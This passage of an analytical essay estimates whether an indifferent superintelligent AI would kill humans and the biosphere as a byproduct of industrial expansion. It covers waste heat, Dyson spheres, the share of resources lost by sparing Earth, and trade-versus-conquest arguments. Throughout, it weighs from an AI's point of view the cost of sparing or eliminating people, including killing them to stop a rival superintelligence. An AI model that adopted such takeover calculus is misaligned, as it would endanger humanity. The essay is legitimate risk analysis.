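These examples are about giving something up, so they are a better guide to sunlight than to wood. An AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors takes the Earth's light by default and would need extra effort to leave a gap. The energy in living things, by contrast, takes extra effort to collect, and the AI could collect it only once. If Arnault's $170 billion stands for a year of the Sun's output, that energy is worth about 28 cents. Arnault might well not bother to pick up 28 cents, but whether an AI would bother depends on how busy its machines are. The comparison therefore can't settle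 whether an AI would harvest the biosphere, but it does show that the size of the solar system gives an indifferent AI no reason to let sunlight through.

Some critics also found the comparison unfair because Arnault does give to charity. Yudkowsky had said that he wasn't denying this, and his defenders replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, so a particular stranger still shouldn't expect a cheque. Another critic objected that people would be asking to keep something they already have. In this critic's version, someone founds a company that earns $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and builds it into a business earning $170 billion a year. If the founder then asked for the old $77 as a pension, most people would expect Arnault to agree.

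The pension describes humanity's position better, but Arnault would pay it out of fairness, pity or concern for his reputation. A completely indifferent AI would have no fairness or pity, and would care about its reputation only if others' opinions could affect its plans. The critics' examples therefore give reasons to doubt the assumption behind Yudkowsky's comparison, that an AI would be completely indifferent.

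Even so, Yudkowsky slightly understates how much the size of the solar system matters. In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion would be between 17 cents and $170. Arnault would need to care only slightly about a stranger to give them $77, whereas someone who had only $200 would need to care a great deal.

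## Would living things survive if nobody wanted their matter?

An AI could decide that trees and people weren't worth harvesting and still kill nearly all of them. The baiji, a Chinese river dolphin, died out because of nets and ships that had other purposes. In the same way, an AI's industry could kill by heating the planet, polluting the air or blocking sunlight.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this might happen without anyone intending it. In one scenario, robots become the main producers and customers in the world economy. In one region after another, farmland comes to earn more from solar panels than from crops. Pollution that poisons people builds up because it doesn't harm machines. Machines kill the people who rebel, and most of the rest starve. The scenario involves many robots trading with one another,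 but a single AI that needed electricity and didn't need crops would have the same reason to cover farmland with solar panels.

### Heat from industry on Earth

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much waste heat a planet can tolerate. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, or 340 averaged over the Earth's whole surface. The Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10^17 watts.

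People used a little over 600 billion billion joules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts, or one six-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal that sunlight.

A warm body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet has to become only 19% hotter to shed twice as much heat. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 degrees above absolute zero (15°C). With extra heat from industry, it would settle at

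**288 × (1 + extra heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)**

If industry released 1% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the Earth's surface would warm by about 0.7°C, to 288.7 K. At 100%, it would warm by 54°C, to about 342 K. The table also includes the danger levels that Balbi and Lingam take from other research.

| Industry's heat, watts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Warming | Possible effect |
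|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^15 | 1% | 6 | 0.7°C | |
| 1.0 × 10^16 | 9% | 9 | 6°C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 2.1 × 10^16 | 18% | 10 | 12°C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals |
| 8.8 × 10^16 | 72% | 12 | 42°C | The planet begins to lose its water |
| 1.2 × 10^17 | 100% | 13 | 54°C | |

These temperatures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice that exposes darker ground and warmer air that holds more water vapour. When Balbi and Lingam tried it on a projection for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula does account for the greenhouse gases already in the air, which is why 10^16 watts produces nearly 6°C of warming here and only 4°C in Freitas's paper on ecophagy.

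Freitas had set a much stricter limit a year before that paper, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). He wrote that climatologists thought 2 × 10^15 watts might melt the polar ice caps, and he put the most heat that people could safely release at about 10^15 watts, roughly 50 times what they release now. He wanted to leave the world's ecology much as it is, whereas Balbi and Lingam were looking for the point at which it fails.

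Today's computers are far below both limits. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 billion watts, about 1/18,000 of Freitas's limit. The agency's latest projection for 2030 is roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If their electricity use kept doubling every five years, data centres alone would reach Freitas's limit in about 70 years.

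The danger comes from faster growth. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial age, and at that rate 13 doublings would take about 450 years. If an AI's industry doubled every six months, they would take little more than six years. Warming would rise from 6°C to 42°C in roughly the last year and a half, leaving living things almost no time to adapt.

Some life would probably survive even then. An average of 69°C would kill trees, crops and animals almost everywhere, but bacteria in hot springs live at higher temperatures, and microbes deep underground might be largely unaffected for a long time.

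### Solar panels shade before they heat

The doublings in the table are for energy from fuel, nuclear reactors or sunlight sent down from space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because they warm the planet only by absorbing light it would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they absorb.

Covering all the world's land with such panels would warm the Earth by 8 or 9°C, by the same formula, but land plants would already have died for lack of light. Clamons calculates that if solar power kept growing at its present rate, by about 2070 panels would be absorbing more light than the whole Earth receives. He expects growth to level off before then. People would presumably object to losing their farmland, but an AI in control of the Earth could ignore them.

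Plants and plankton use only about 0.5% of the light absorbed at the Earth's surface, so there is enough for both them and solar panels. An AI might well start by putting its panels in deserts, but it would move on to forests and fields when the deserts were full, or sooner if it wanted power near a factory or port.

### Water and air

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI might boil off the oceans as coolant. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms of water, so this would take nearly 4 × 10^27 joules. An industry releasing as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight would need about a thousand years to do it. Finishing in ten years would take 100 times as much power, far more than solar panels on Earth could collect.

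Using the oceans as a coolant without boiling them is much easier. The same industry would take about a year and a half to warm all the seawater by 1°C, if it spread the heat evenly. An AI in a hurry could run its machines well above the level that the Earth can sustain and let the sea store the heat for a few years. Fish and coral would die long before the water boiled, partly because warm water holds less oxygen. The AI couldn't rely on this for long, because all the heat must eventually escape to space, and steam in the atmosphere would trap more of it.

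Changes to the air could do damage sooner than waste heat. Balbi and Lingam report that greenhouse gases from human activity now trap 2.7 watts per square metre, while waste heat adds 0.04. An AI that began by burning coal and gas could wreck the climate while its waste heat still had little effect. It would also have no reason to filter out mercury or acid fumes unless they damaged its equipment.

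An AI might later want to cool the planet for its machines, which could be just as deadly. Freitas considered giant sunshades and the removal of greenhouse gases as ways to allow more industrial heat. He rejected sunshades because they would devastate photosynthesis and, he thought, would do little to cool the surface. Balbi and Lingam, however, list them as a possible way to offset waste heat. The arithmetic supports this, since blocking all sunlight would let industry release another 1.2 × 10^17 watts with no warming. Freitas also calculated that removing every greenhouse gas would raise his limit on industrial heat by a factor of 10 to 20 at most. Plants need both sunlight and carbon dioxide, but an AI indifferent to them wouldn't count that against either plan.

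### Collectors around the Sun

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares predicts that a Dyson sphere would freeze the Earth. According to the supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, infrared radiation from the collectors would cook it. The two predictions seem to conflict, but each could be right because the result depends on the sphere's design.

Collectors that use sunlight to run computers turn it into heat, which they have to radiate away as infrared. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) notes that the outer temperature of a shell of collectors around a star depends only on the star's output and the shell's radius. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, that temperature would be about 360°C.

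If a complete shell there radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive as much energy as before, but all of it as infrared. The temperature on the ground is hard to predict, because the air would absorb much of the infrared high up. Plants would die in any case, since they can't photosynthesize with infrared from a shell at that temperature. The Earth would freeze, as Soares expects, if the AI pointed the infrared elsewhere or used most of the energy to launch probes out of the solar system.

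Leaving a gap in the shell would give the Earth its daylight back, but the rest of the shell would still send it infrared. The Earth would then receive its normal sunlight plus about the same amount of energy from the collectors. That is at least as much extra energy as in the 100% row of the table, where the warming is 54°C. The AI would have to keep the gap open and also aim the infrared away from the Earth.

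The gap has to follow the Earth around the Sun. According to the supplement, this is difficult because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth. At Mercury's distance, they complete an orbit in 88 days, so a hole in the swarm would soon move out of line with the Earth and other collectors would take its place. Tilting their orbits doesn't solve the problem, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice. Each collector that came between the Earth and the Sun would have to stay edge-on for several hours to let the light past.

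The gap would also have to be much wider than the Earth. The Sun is more than 100 times as wide as the Earth, so for all of it to be visible from the ground, a gap at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, more than twice the distance to the Moon. That is about 14 millionths of the shell's area, some 30,000 times the share of sunlight in Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault. Collectors farther out could still catch most of the light that missed the Earth.

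The collectors would also have to direct their infrared away from the Earth. A hot surface radiates over a wide range of directions, so every collector with a line of sight to the Earth would need a shield, or radiators that it could keep turned away as it moved. This is physically possible, but it would need constant upkeep, and an AI that didn't care about the Earth would have no reason to repair a collector stuck in the wrong position.

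Building farther out would avoid some of these problems. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) found that a sphere of solar cells around the Sun would have to extend beyond the Earth's orbit for the cells to stay cool enough to work well while life continued on Earth. Collectors at that distance wouldn't block the Earth's sunlight, but they would send heat back towards it. Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, reports that a large, complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140°C.

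Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would capture 4% of the Sun's power, about 800 billion times what people use now, and would warm the Earth by less than 3°C. An AI might choose that distance anyway, because solar cells and computers work more efficiently when cool. But the partial sphere would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, and an AI with an open-ended goal would have little reason to stop at 4%.

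### Which comes first?

The heat figures support Christiano's view that rapid industry is a greater danger to life than a Dyson sphere. Industry on Earth could warm the planet by 6°C with about a forty-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that did most of its early building here would do fatal damage long before its collectors dimmed the Sun. It also wouldn't need to take a planet apart first, only to burn fuel, run reactors and cover land, as people already do, on a much larger scale.

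Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly predicts that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, "probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion." For AI takeovers in general, it estimates about a 25% chance that industry would kill a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. These are admittedly rough guesses, and they aren't higher mainly because of the post's view that AIs would probably have some small reason to keep people alive. Christiano also thought that deaths from complete indifference were less likely than deaths in a war between AIs or during the takeover itself.

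### Could the AI move its industry off the Earth?

An AI has a good reason to do its heavy industry away from Earth. Even if its machines could tolerate an Earth that averaged 100°C, the planet could shed only about twice as much industrial heat as it now absorbs from sunlight, which is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. Freitas concluded that people could avoid the heat limit in the long run only by moving into space, and Balbi and Lingam suggest that a technological species could put its most energy-intensive work on worlds where nothing lives. If the AI moved its industry early enough, the Earth might never get dangerously hot.

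Whether the AI would move in time depends on how large an industry it could start with in space and how fast that industry could grow. Suppose it lands a factory on Mercury that runs on a million watts. Industry there would need 30 doublings to reach 10^15 watts, Freitas's limit for the Earth, while industry on Earth would need only six. If both double every six months, Earth's industry gets there in three years and Mercury's in fifteen. Mercury's would have to grow about five times as fast to get there first. A first factory a thousand times larger would still need 20 doublings.

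The AI could avoid the damage by limiting its expansion on Earth until its industry in space caught up, but this would delay its growth. If the space factories doubled every few weeks, the delay might be very short, and a large expansion on Earth would hardly be worth starting. If they still needed chips and spare parts from Earth, the AI would have to keep expanding here. A race with other AIs would also discourage waiting, because an AI that waited could lose most of the resources to its rivals.

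An indifferent AI that moved into space might still keep its factories on Earth. It would run them for as long as they were useful, at whatever temperature suited the machines. If its industry in space kept growing, it would eventually start to block the Sun. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit that doubled every year would block less than 1% of the Earth's sunlight seven years before it was complete, and half of it one year before.

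## How much would an AI lose by sparing the Earth?

To avoid this damage, an AI would have to build less on Earth, clean up after its factories and let sunlight through its collectors. It would give up a share of its eventual resources by doing so. Two obvious ways to estimate that share are by the matter the AI would leave unused and by the time it would lose.

### The matter it would leave alone

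All the people on Earth weigh about 5 × 10^11 kilograms, and the planets weigh about 2.7 × 10^27, so human bodies equal about 2 × 10^-16 of the planets' mass. An AI that spared people would lose that fraction of its potential gain if it stayed in the solar system, could use any atom, wanted only atoms, and gained the same amount from every kilogram.

Even on those assumptions, the figure is too low, because it leaves out the habitats people would need to survive in space. Turchin (2021) includes them in *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay he wrote partly for AIs to read, hoping to persuade a hostile one to keep people alive. If each person needs 10 tonnes of space station, everyone together needs about 100 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and Turchin counts it as only half of the easily reachable solid matter in the inner solar system. Housing everyone would therefore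 take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter.

Ten tonnes per person is optimistic. By Turchin's figures, the International Space Station weighs 300 tonnes and supports six people, or 50 tonnes per person. It also depends on supplies from the ground. But using 50 tonnes raises the share to only about four parts in 100 billion.

Leaving the whole Earth alone would mean giving up far more matter. Turchin says that the Earth weighs nearly as much as Mercury, Venus and Mars together, and that preserving it would be the biggest sacrifice of all the options for an AI in its early stages. But the Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets and three millionths of the mass of the Sun. The share would be even smaller for an AI that could leave the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion bright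 galaxies. If each has as many stars as ours, together they have about 10^21 stars, and the Earth's mass is about three parts in 10^27 of the mass of those stars.

These shares are so small that almost any other loss would outweigh them. Suppose the AI took the material for everyone's habitats from Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines could take the planet apart in 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. The habitats would need about three ten-billionths of Mercury, which the machines would remove in a third of a second at their average pace. The AI would lose much more time by holding back its factories on Earth while living things still needed the air, land and sea.

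### Why a delay costs anything

Even without a rival or an imposed deadline, an AI would have limited time to reach distant galaxies, because space is expanding and, according to the most widely accepted theory, the expansion is speeding up. While a probe travels towards a distant galaxy, expansion adds to the distance still ahead of it, and for many galaxies it adds distance too fast for the probe ever to arrive.

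The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving the Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. Nothing from here can ever affect galaxies farther off. The reachable galaxies make up less than 5% of those that astronomers can observe. In about 150 billion years, only the 50 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours will still be within reach.

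Light that sets out a year late falls one light year short, measured by the galaxies' present distances, so the radius of the sphere shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion. For such a small change, the volume shrinks by three times that fraction, so the AI loses about one in every 5.5 billion galaxies it could have reached. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rounds this to "about one part in five billion" a year.

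| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion |
| Five years | 1 in a billion |

Slower probes reach fewer galaxies but lose nearly the same proportion each year. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes at 80% of the speed of light could reach 760 million galaxies, and probes at half the speed of light 116 million. Probes at 99% of the speed of light would lose a little less than one galaxy for each year of delay, while those at half the speed of light would lose one about every 43 years. An AI would gain far more from better engines than from an early start. If it could raise its probes' speed from 80% to 99% of the speed of light, it would reach more than five times as many galaxies, a gain far larger than the loss from waiting a million years.

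The same loss can look enormous when counted in human lives, as Bostrom (2003) did in *Astronomical Waste*. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes ours, has 10^13 stars, that computers around each star could do 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating one person takes about 10^17 operations a second. Those computers could simulate 10^38 people at once, so every second of delay would lose about 10^29 lives. Even counting only biological people, he put the loss at more than 10^13 lives a second.

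Bostrom nevertheless concluded that whether colonisation happens at all matters more than how soon, because galaxies last for billions of years. He estimated that cutting the risk of complete failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate, the delay could be about 50 million years. Bostrom was writing about humanity's future, but the same calculation applies to an AI that wants as much as possible of anything it can make from stars.

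An AI confined to the solar system would have less reason to worry about distant galaxies, but it would still waste sunlight while it waited. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so by waiting a year the AI would again lose roughly one part in five billion of the remaining sunlight.

Ord warns that the standard theory of the universe's expansion isn't settled, and that his limits on which galaxies can be reached may not apply if the expansion doesn't keep accelerating. Galaxies might then stay within reach indefinitely, and an AI that delayed would lose only the energy that stars waste in the meantime, so sparing the Earth would probably mean losing even less.

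### How long would the delay be?

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable enough for people to survive would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". He said the delay depends a lot on how the AI's growth unfolds. On the view he associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he finds implausible, he would expect a delay of hours or days. Presumably, if an AI could rebuild the world's industry in a week, keeping the Earth livable would not delay it by a year.

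Redwood Research reached similar figures in its notes on AI takeover, and gave separate estimates for preserving the Earth and for preserving only people.

| Who | What survives | Delay | Share of resources lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | Everyone, in space stations | Not estimated | Under 1 in 100 billion of the solid matter within easy reach |
| Christiano | People, on a livable Earth | Nearer a month than a year | Between 1 in a trillion and 1 in a billion |
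| Redwood Research | People, in their own bodies | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | Probably well under 1 in a billion |
| Redwood Research | The Earth's environment | Longer than for people alone | Probably under 1 in a billion |
| Redwood Research | People's minds, as computer files | Not estimated | Perhaps 1 in a trillion, or less |

The delays and the shares are consistent. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of just under two days and a billionth to five years, so Christiano's month falls between them. But that agreement only confirms the conversion from time to galaxies. The delays are guesses by people who had plainly thought about the question, and neither source gives a derivation.

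A rough model can illustrate the assumptions behind the guesses. Suppose two AIs each have an industry on Earth that releases 10^15 watts of heat, Freitas's limit for leaving the world's ecology much as it is. The careful AI holds its industry on Earth at that level. The careless one lets its industry double seven more times, until it releases about as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. In each doubling period, both AIs send factories into space in proportion to the size of their industry on Earth. The factories in space double as quickly as those on the ground.

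The careless AI's batches double in size up to the eighth, but each has one doubling less in which to grow than the one before, so all eight end up the same size. After that its industry on Earth stops growing, and its later batches add up to the equivalent of one more, making nine. The careful AI's batches never get bigger, so each ends up half the size of the one before, and together they are equivalent to two. The careless AI therefore has 4.5 times as much industry in space, an amount the careful AI reaches a little over two doublings later.

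| Time industry takes to double | Delay from sparing the Earth | Share of galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 13 months | 1 in 4.6 billion |
| Two weeks | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| One day | 2 days | 1 in 840 billion |

Christiano's figure of a month would therefore fit an industry that doubled about every two weeks. That is extremely fast by human standards, but not for the AI the scenario assumes.

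The exact limit on heat makes little difference. If the careful AI stopped at the amount of energy people use today, a fiftieth of Freitas's limit, it would still be only about three doublings behind. The pace of growth in space matters much more. If factories there took twice as long to double as factories on Earth, the careful AI would fall behind by about four of the longer doublings. With a doubling time of six months on Earth and a year in space, it would lose more than four years, or nearly a billionth of the galaxies.

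The model covers only heat. A careful AI would also have to keep its solar panels off most forests and farmland and filter its fumes, which would slow it down well before it reached 10^15 watts. It would have to leave the wood unburned too. In the earlier example, burning wood to speed up the first solar factories put the AI three and a half months ahead. Without that lead, it would lose about one part in 17 billion. The delay would be about a quarter of the delay from limiting heat, so it is more than Christiano's rounding error, but only because the AI is short of electricity and has nothing better to burn.

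Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury suggests an upper limit on the loss. It needs almost nothing from the Earth except the first machines, and it allows five years to turn each load of material into working collectors. An AI that did no heavy industry on Earth could follow that plan and finish in 31 years. Compared with an AI that could do the whole job instantly, it would lose only about one part in 160 million of the galaxies. The plan assumes machines that can run and copy themselves on Mercury, but an AI without such machines could hardly colonise other galaxies.

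### Keeping the Sun on

Once the AI had collectors around the Sun, sparing the Earth would also mean leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the planet and aiming the collectors' waste heat elsewhere.

For an AI intent on colonising other galaxies, the lost sunlight would hardly matter. The gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth would take up about 14 millionths of a shell at Mercury's distance, and would lengthen Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch of intergalactic probes by a third of a second. The AI could even build Peters's partial sphere, which would leave the Earth livable but capture only 4% of the Sun's power. Once the AI had built it, the launch would take about six days, and the delay would reduce what the AI could colonise by roughly one part in 300 billion.

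That result depends on the six-hour figure, which assumes that the machine arriving in each galaxy weighs 30 grams, including its AI. With 500-tonne machines, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, the same launch would take 11,400 years using the full output of the Sun, and 25 times as long using 4% of it. The AI would lose about one galaxy in 18,000 because of the extra wait, which is tens of thousands of times more than a billionth. But it could avoid the wait by sending a few machines to nearby stars, building collectors there and launching from those.

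### The price of guarding people

Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a second superintelligence. He may well be right, but we would still need to know how many resources the watching would take. Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the people themselves.

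The remaining risk could be worse for the AI than the burden of keeping guards. By Bostrom's reasoning, an extra one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad for an AI as a five-year delay. If sparing people left even that much danger, it would outweigh the month that Christiano expects the AI to lose by protecting the climate. His figure is for serious inconvenience, though, and people on one planet would find it very hard to defeat an AI with machines in many star systems. The danger would be greatest before the AI had spread.

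None of this applies to trees, fish or bacteria, which can't build a rival. An AI worried only about competition would have a reason to get rid of people but not anything else.

### Saving people without saving the Earth

The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources would not protect other living things. Redwood Research points out that an AI with a very slight preference for keeping people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping the survivors in a shelter. Even Christiano's estimate is for an Earth livable enough for people, which could have much less other life than it has now.

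A shelter would have to do what the biosphere now does for people. Humanity needs about 800 gigawatts of food energy. If growing crops under lamps took 100 times as much energy as the food contained, feeding everyone would take 8 × 10^13 watts, about four times the power people use today. That would be about one part in 1,500 of the power used by an AI whose industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and about two parts in ten trillion of the power available to an AI with collectors all around the Sun.

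The AI would also have the resources to move people into space. Lifting 5 × 10^11 kilograms of people out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 3 × 10^19 joules, about as much energy as the sunlight reaching the Earth in three minutes. Real rockets would need many times more, and the passengers would need air, seats and somewhere to live. But the AI could build space stations from material on the Moon or the asteroids instead of lifting them off the Earth.

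Saving only a few people would take fewer resources. Turchin suggests that a small group would need a single base weighing several thousand tonnes or less. At 10 tonnes per person, that base could support a few hundred people, and nearly everyone else could die.

Storing minds would take the least matter. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that recording the connections in one human brain would take 100 terabytes. They put the densest storage anyone can reasonably imagine, a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, at 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. At that density, the records of all 8 billion people would fit into about 130 grams. Turchin's "several milligrams" would hold only a few hundred thousand of them, but either amount is negligible compared with the mass of the Earth.

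The hardest part would be scanning the brains, which nobody knows how to do. A delay of nearly two days would use up Redwood Research's trillionth, and whether that is long enough depends entirely on the AI's technology. It is also doubtful whether the uploaded people would have survived. Redwood Research counts an uploaded person as dead unless the person agreed to the procedure or would have accepted it on reflection.

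An AI could keep the DNA sequences of other species in the same way, using very few resources. But a file of an oak's genome would not preserve a living oak, or a wood with its fungi, insects and soil. Keeping the biosphere alive means keeping the Earth's climate, sunlight, water and much of its land roughly as they are, so the AI would have no easy alternative to limiting its industry.

### A price that falls as the AI grows

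Turchin argues that the relative value of people's atoms falls as an AI spreads through space. The share of the AI's resources needed to look after people also falls. His 100 billion tonnes of space station would take about 10^22 joules to make, at the 100 megajoules per kilogram that Freitas allowed for building machines.

| Power available to the AI | Watts | Time to make habitats for everyone, using all of it |
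|---|---|---|
| As much as people use today | 2 × 10^13 | 16 years |
| Freitas's limit for the Earth | 10^15 | 4 months |
| As much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1 day |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | Under a ten-thousandth of a second |

An AI that wanted to move everyone off the Earth would therefore do best to wait until it was much more powerful. But people would need the habitats before industry made the Earth unlivable. If the AI stopped at Freitas's limit and spent four months building the habitats, it might lose more time than it would by leaving the Earth alone.

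The loss from sparing the whole Earth also shrinks as the AI expands. While the AI can build only on Earth, staying within Freitas's limit means giving up more than 99% of the industry it could otherwise run. Once it has surrounded the Sun, it gives up about 14 millionths of its collecting area, plus whatever resources it uses to steer the collectors and their heat. Once it has spread to 10^21 stars, that same area is about one part in 10^26 of its total.

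Giving up 99% of its industry would delay a patient AI's growth by only a few doublings. The AI would still get almost everything later, and would lose only the galaxies that moved out of reach during the delay. Its eventual loss can therefore be less than a billionth of the total. The same delay would matter far more to an AI that was racing a rival or cared mainly about the next few years.

If an AI ignored living things until sparing them took only a tiny share of its resources, its early industry could already have killed most of them. Turchin asks any AI that feels it must kill people to do it reversibly, by freezing or at least scanning their brains, so that it could bring them back when resources were more plentiful. Even if that worked for people, restoring the biosphere would require doing the same for millions of other species and rebuilding their habitats.

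## Could living things be worth more to an AI intact?

An AI with no affection for living things would still keep them if it gained more than it gave up by doing so. Sparing the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, so even a minor benefit could be enough. But the AI would have no reason to keep the biosphere alive if it could get the same benefit using fewer resources.

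### Trade and the trader's keep

Some people expect an AI to trade with humanity, often citing David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A country has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its neighbour does. This can be true even if the country is slower than its neighbour at making everything.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

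| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs. But in the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one. So Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with 30 of each, and Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania five compared with making everything itself.

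Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes the Sylvanians survive. It compares trading with them to leaving them alone, and omits taking their land. If Freedonia could save three hours by seizing Sylvania's fields, it would do better without a trading partner. He points out that Europeans in the Americas didn't necessarily gain more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight by imagining someone who hopes to get $77 from Bernard Arnault for an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of enjoyment from the cookie, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, for the AI to gain by leaving the Earth its sunlight, the Earth would have to supply something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could make with the same light. He thinks it would be odd if the Earth could do that.

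The earlier figures for food and computing suggest he is right about an AI that is short of energy. Feeding one person on crops grown under lamps might take 10,000 watts, which is enough to run and cool four Rubin chips. If they used 4-bit numbers, the four chips together could do about 140 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain. Operations aren't the same as useful work, but a person would have to get far more useful work out of each operation to make up the difference.

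### Why people don't pay ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that they are wrong about why. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops and carrying glue into small cracks.

She also estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so $5 a day might be enough to hire them. A human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour. Based on how long meat ants take to strip a small carcass, she estimates that a colony could move 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

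She argues that people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what to do or promise them anything in return. Even a simple deal, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house, would help both sides. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle.

Grace is right that weak creatures can still be useful. But her ants can do things that people can't, and she concedes that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. People also can't turn an ant colony's food into a better cleaner. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, partly a reply to Grace, Soares says that a capable AI stops trading with a person once it can rearrange the person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it doesn't have to pay. It could also replace the person with a drone made from rock, without using the person's atoms.

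### When would an AI hire people?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a more detailed case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that AIs and people have more to gain from doing business than from fighting.

In one example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty would take an hour and charge $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the job better itself, because steering repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. In return, it might give them something that takes it little effort to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

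People hire help because their time is limited. An AI can run copies of itself, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to run short of chips or energy instead. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark," because people need energy to live. But people don't need AI chips, so an AI that was short of chips and had plenty of energy could gain by hiring them, however intelligent it became.

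A commenter on *AI alignment through comparative advantage* objects that an AI, unlike a person, can increase the amount of work it can do by adding more of itself. Another objection, in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, is that the resources that keep people alive could produce more AI labour instead. Both objections depend on how long chips would stay scarce, and so on how easily the AI can build machines.

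While an AI's industry is growing, chips and robots are scarce, so a human technician might be worth hiring. But if the number of machines doubles every few months and the number of technicians doesn't, people will soon do a negligible share of the work. Meanwhile, keeping the Earth cool enough for people will hold back more and more industry. When growth on Earth stops, it will probably be for lack of land or cooling, both of which people also need.

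Salib and Goldstein also use a simple game to argue that trade can be worth more than conquest. Each side gains 3 points from a round of trade, while a successful surprise attack gains 5,000 points and ends the game, so trade yields more after 1,667 rounds. They leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. At some discount rates, though, no number of rounds is enough. If each round is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total from trade never exceeds 3,000 points. The numbers are only illustrative, but an AI that values early gains more than later ones could easily prefer conquest.

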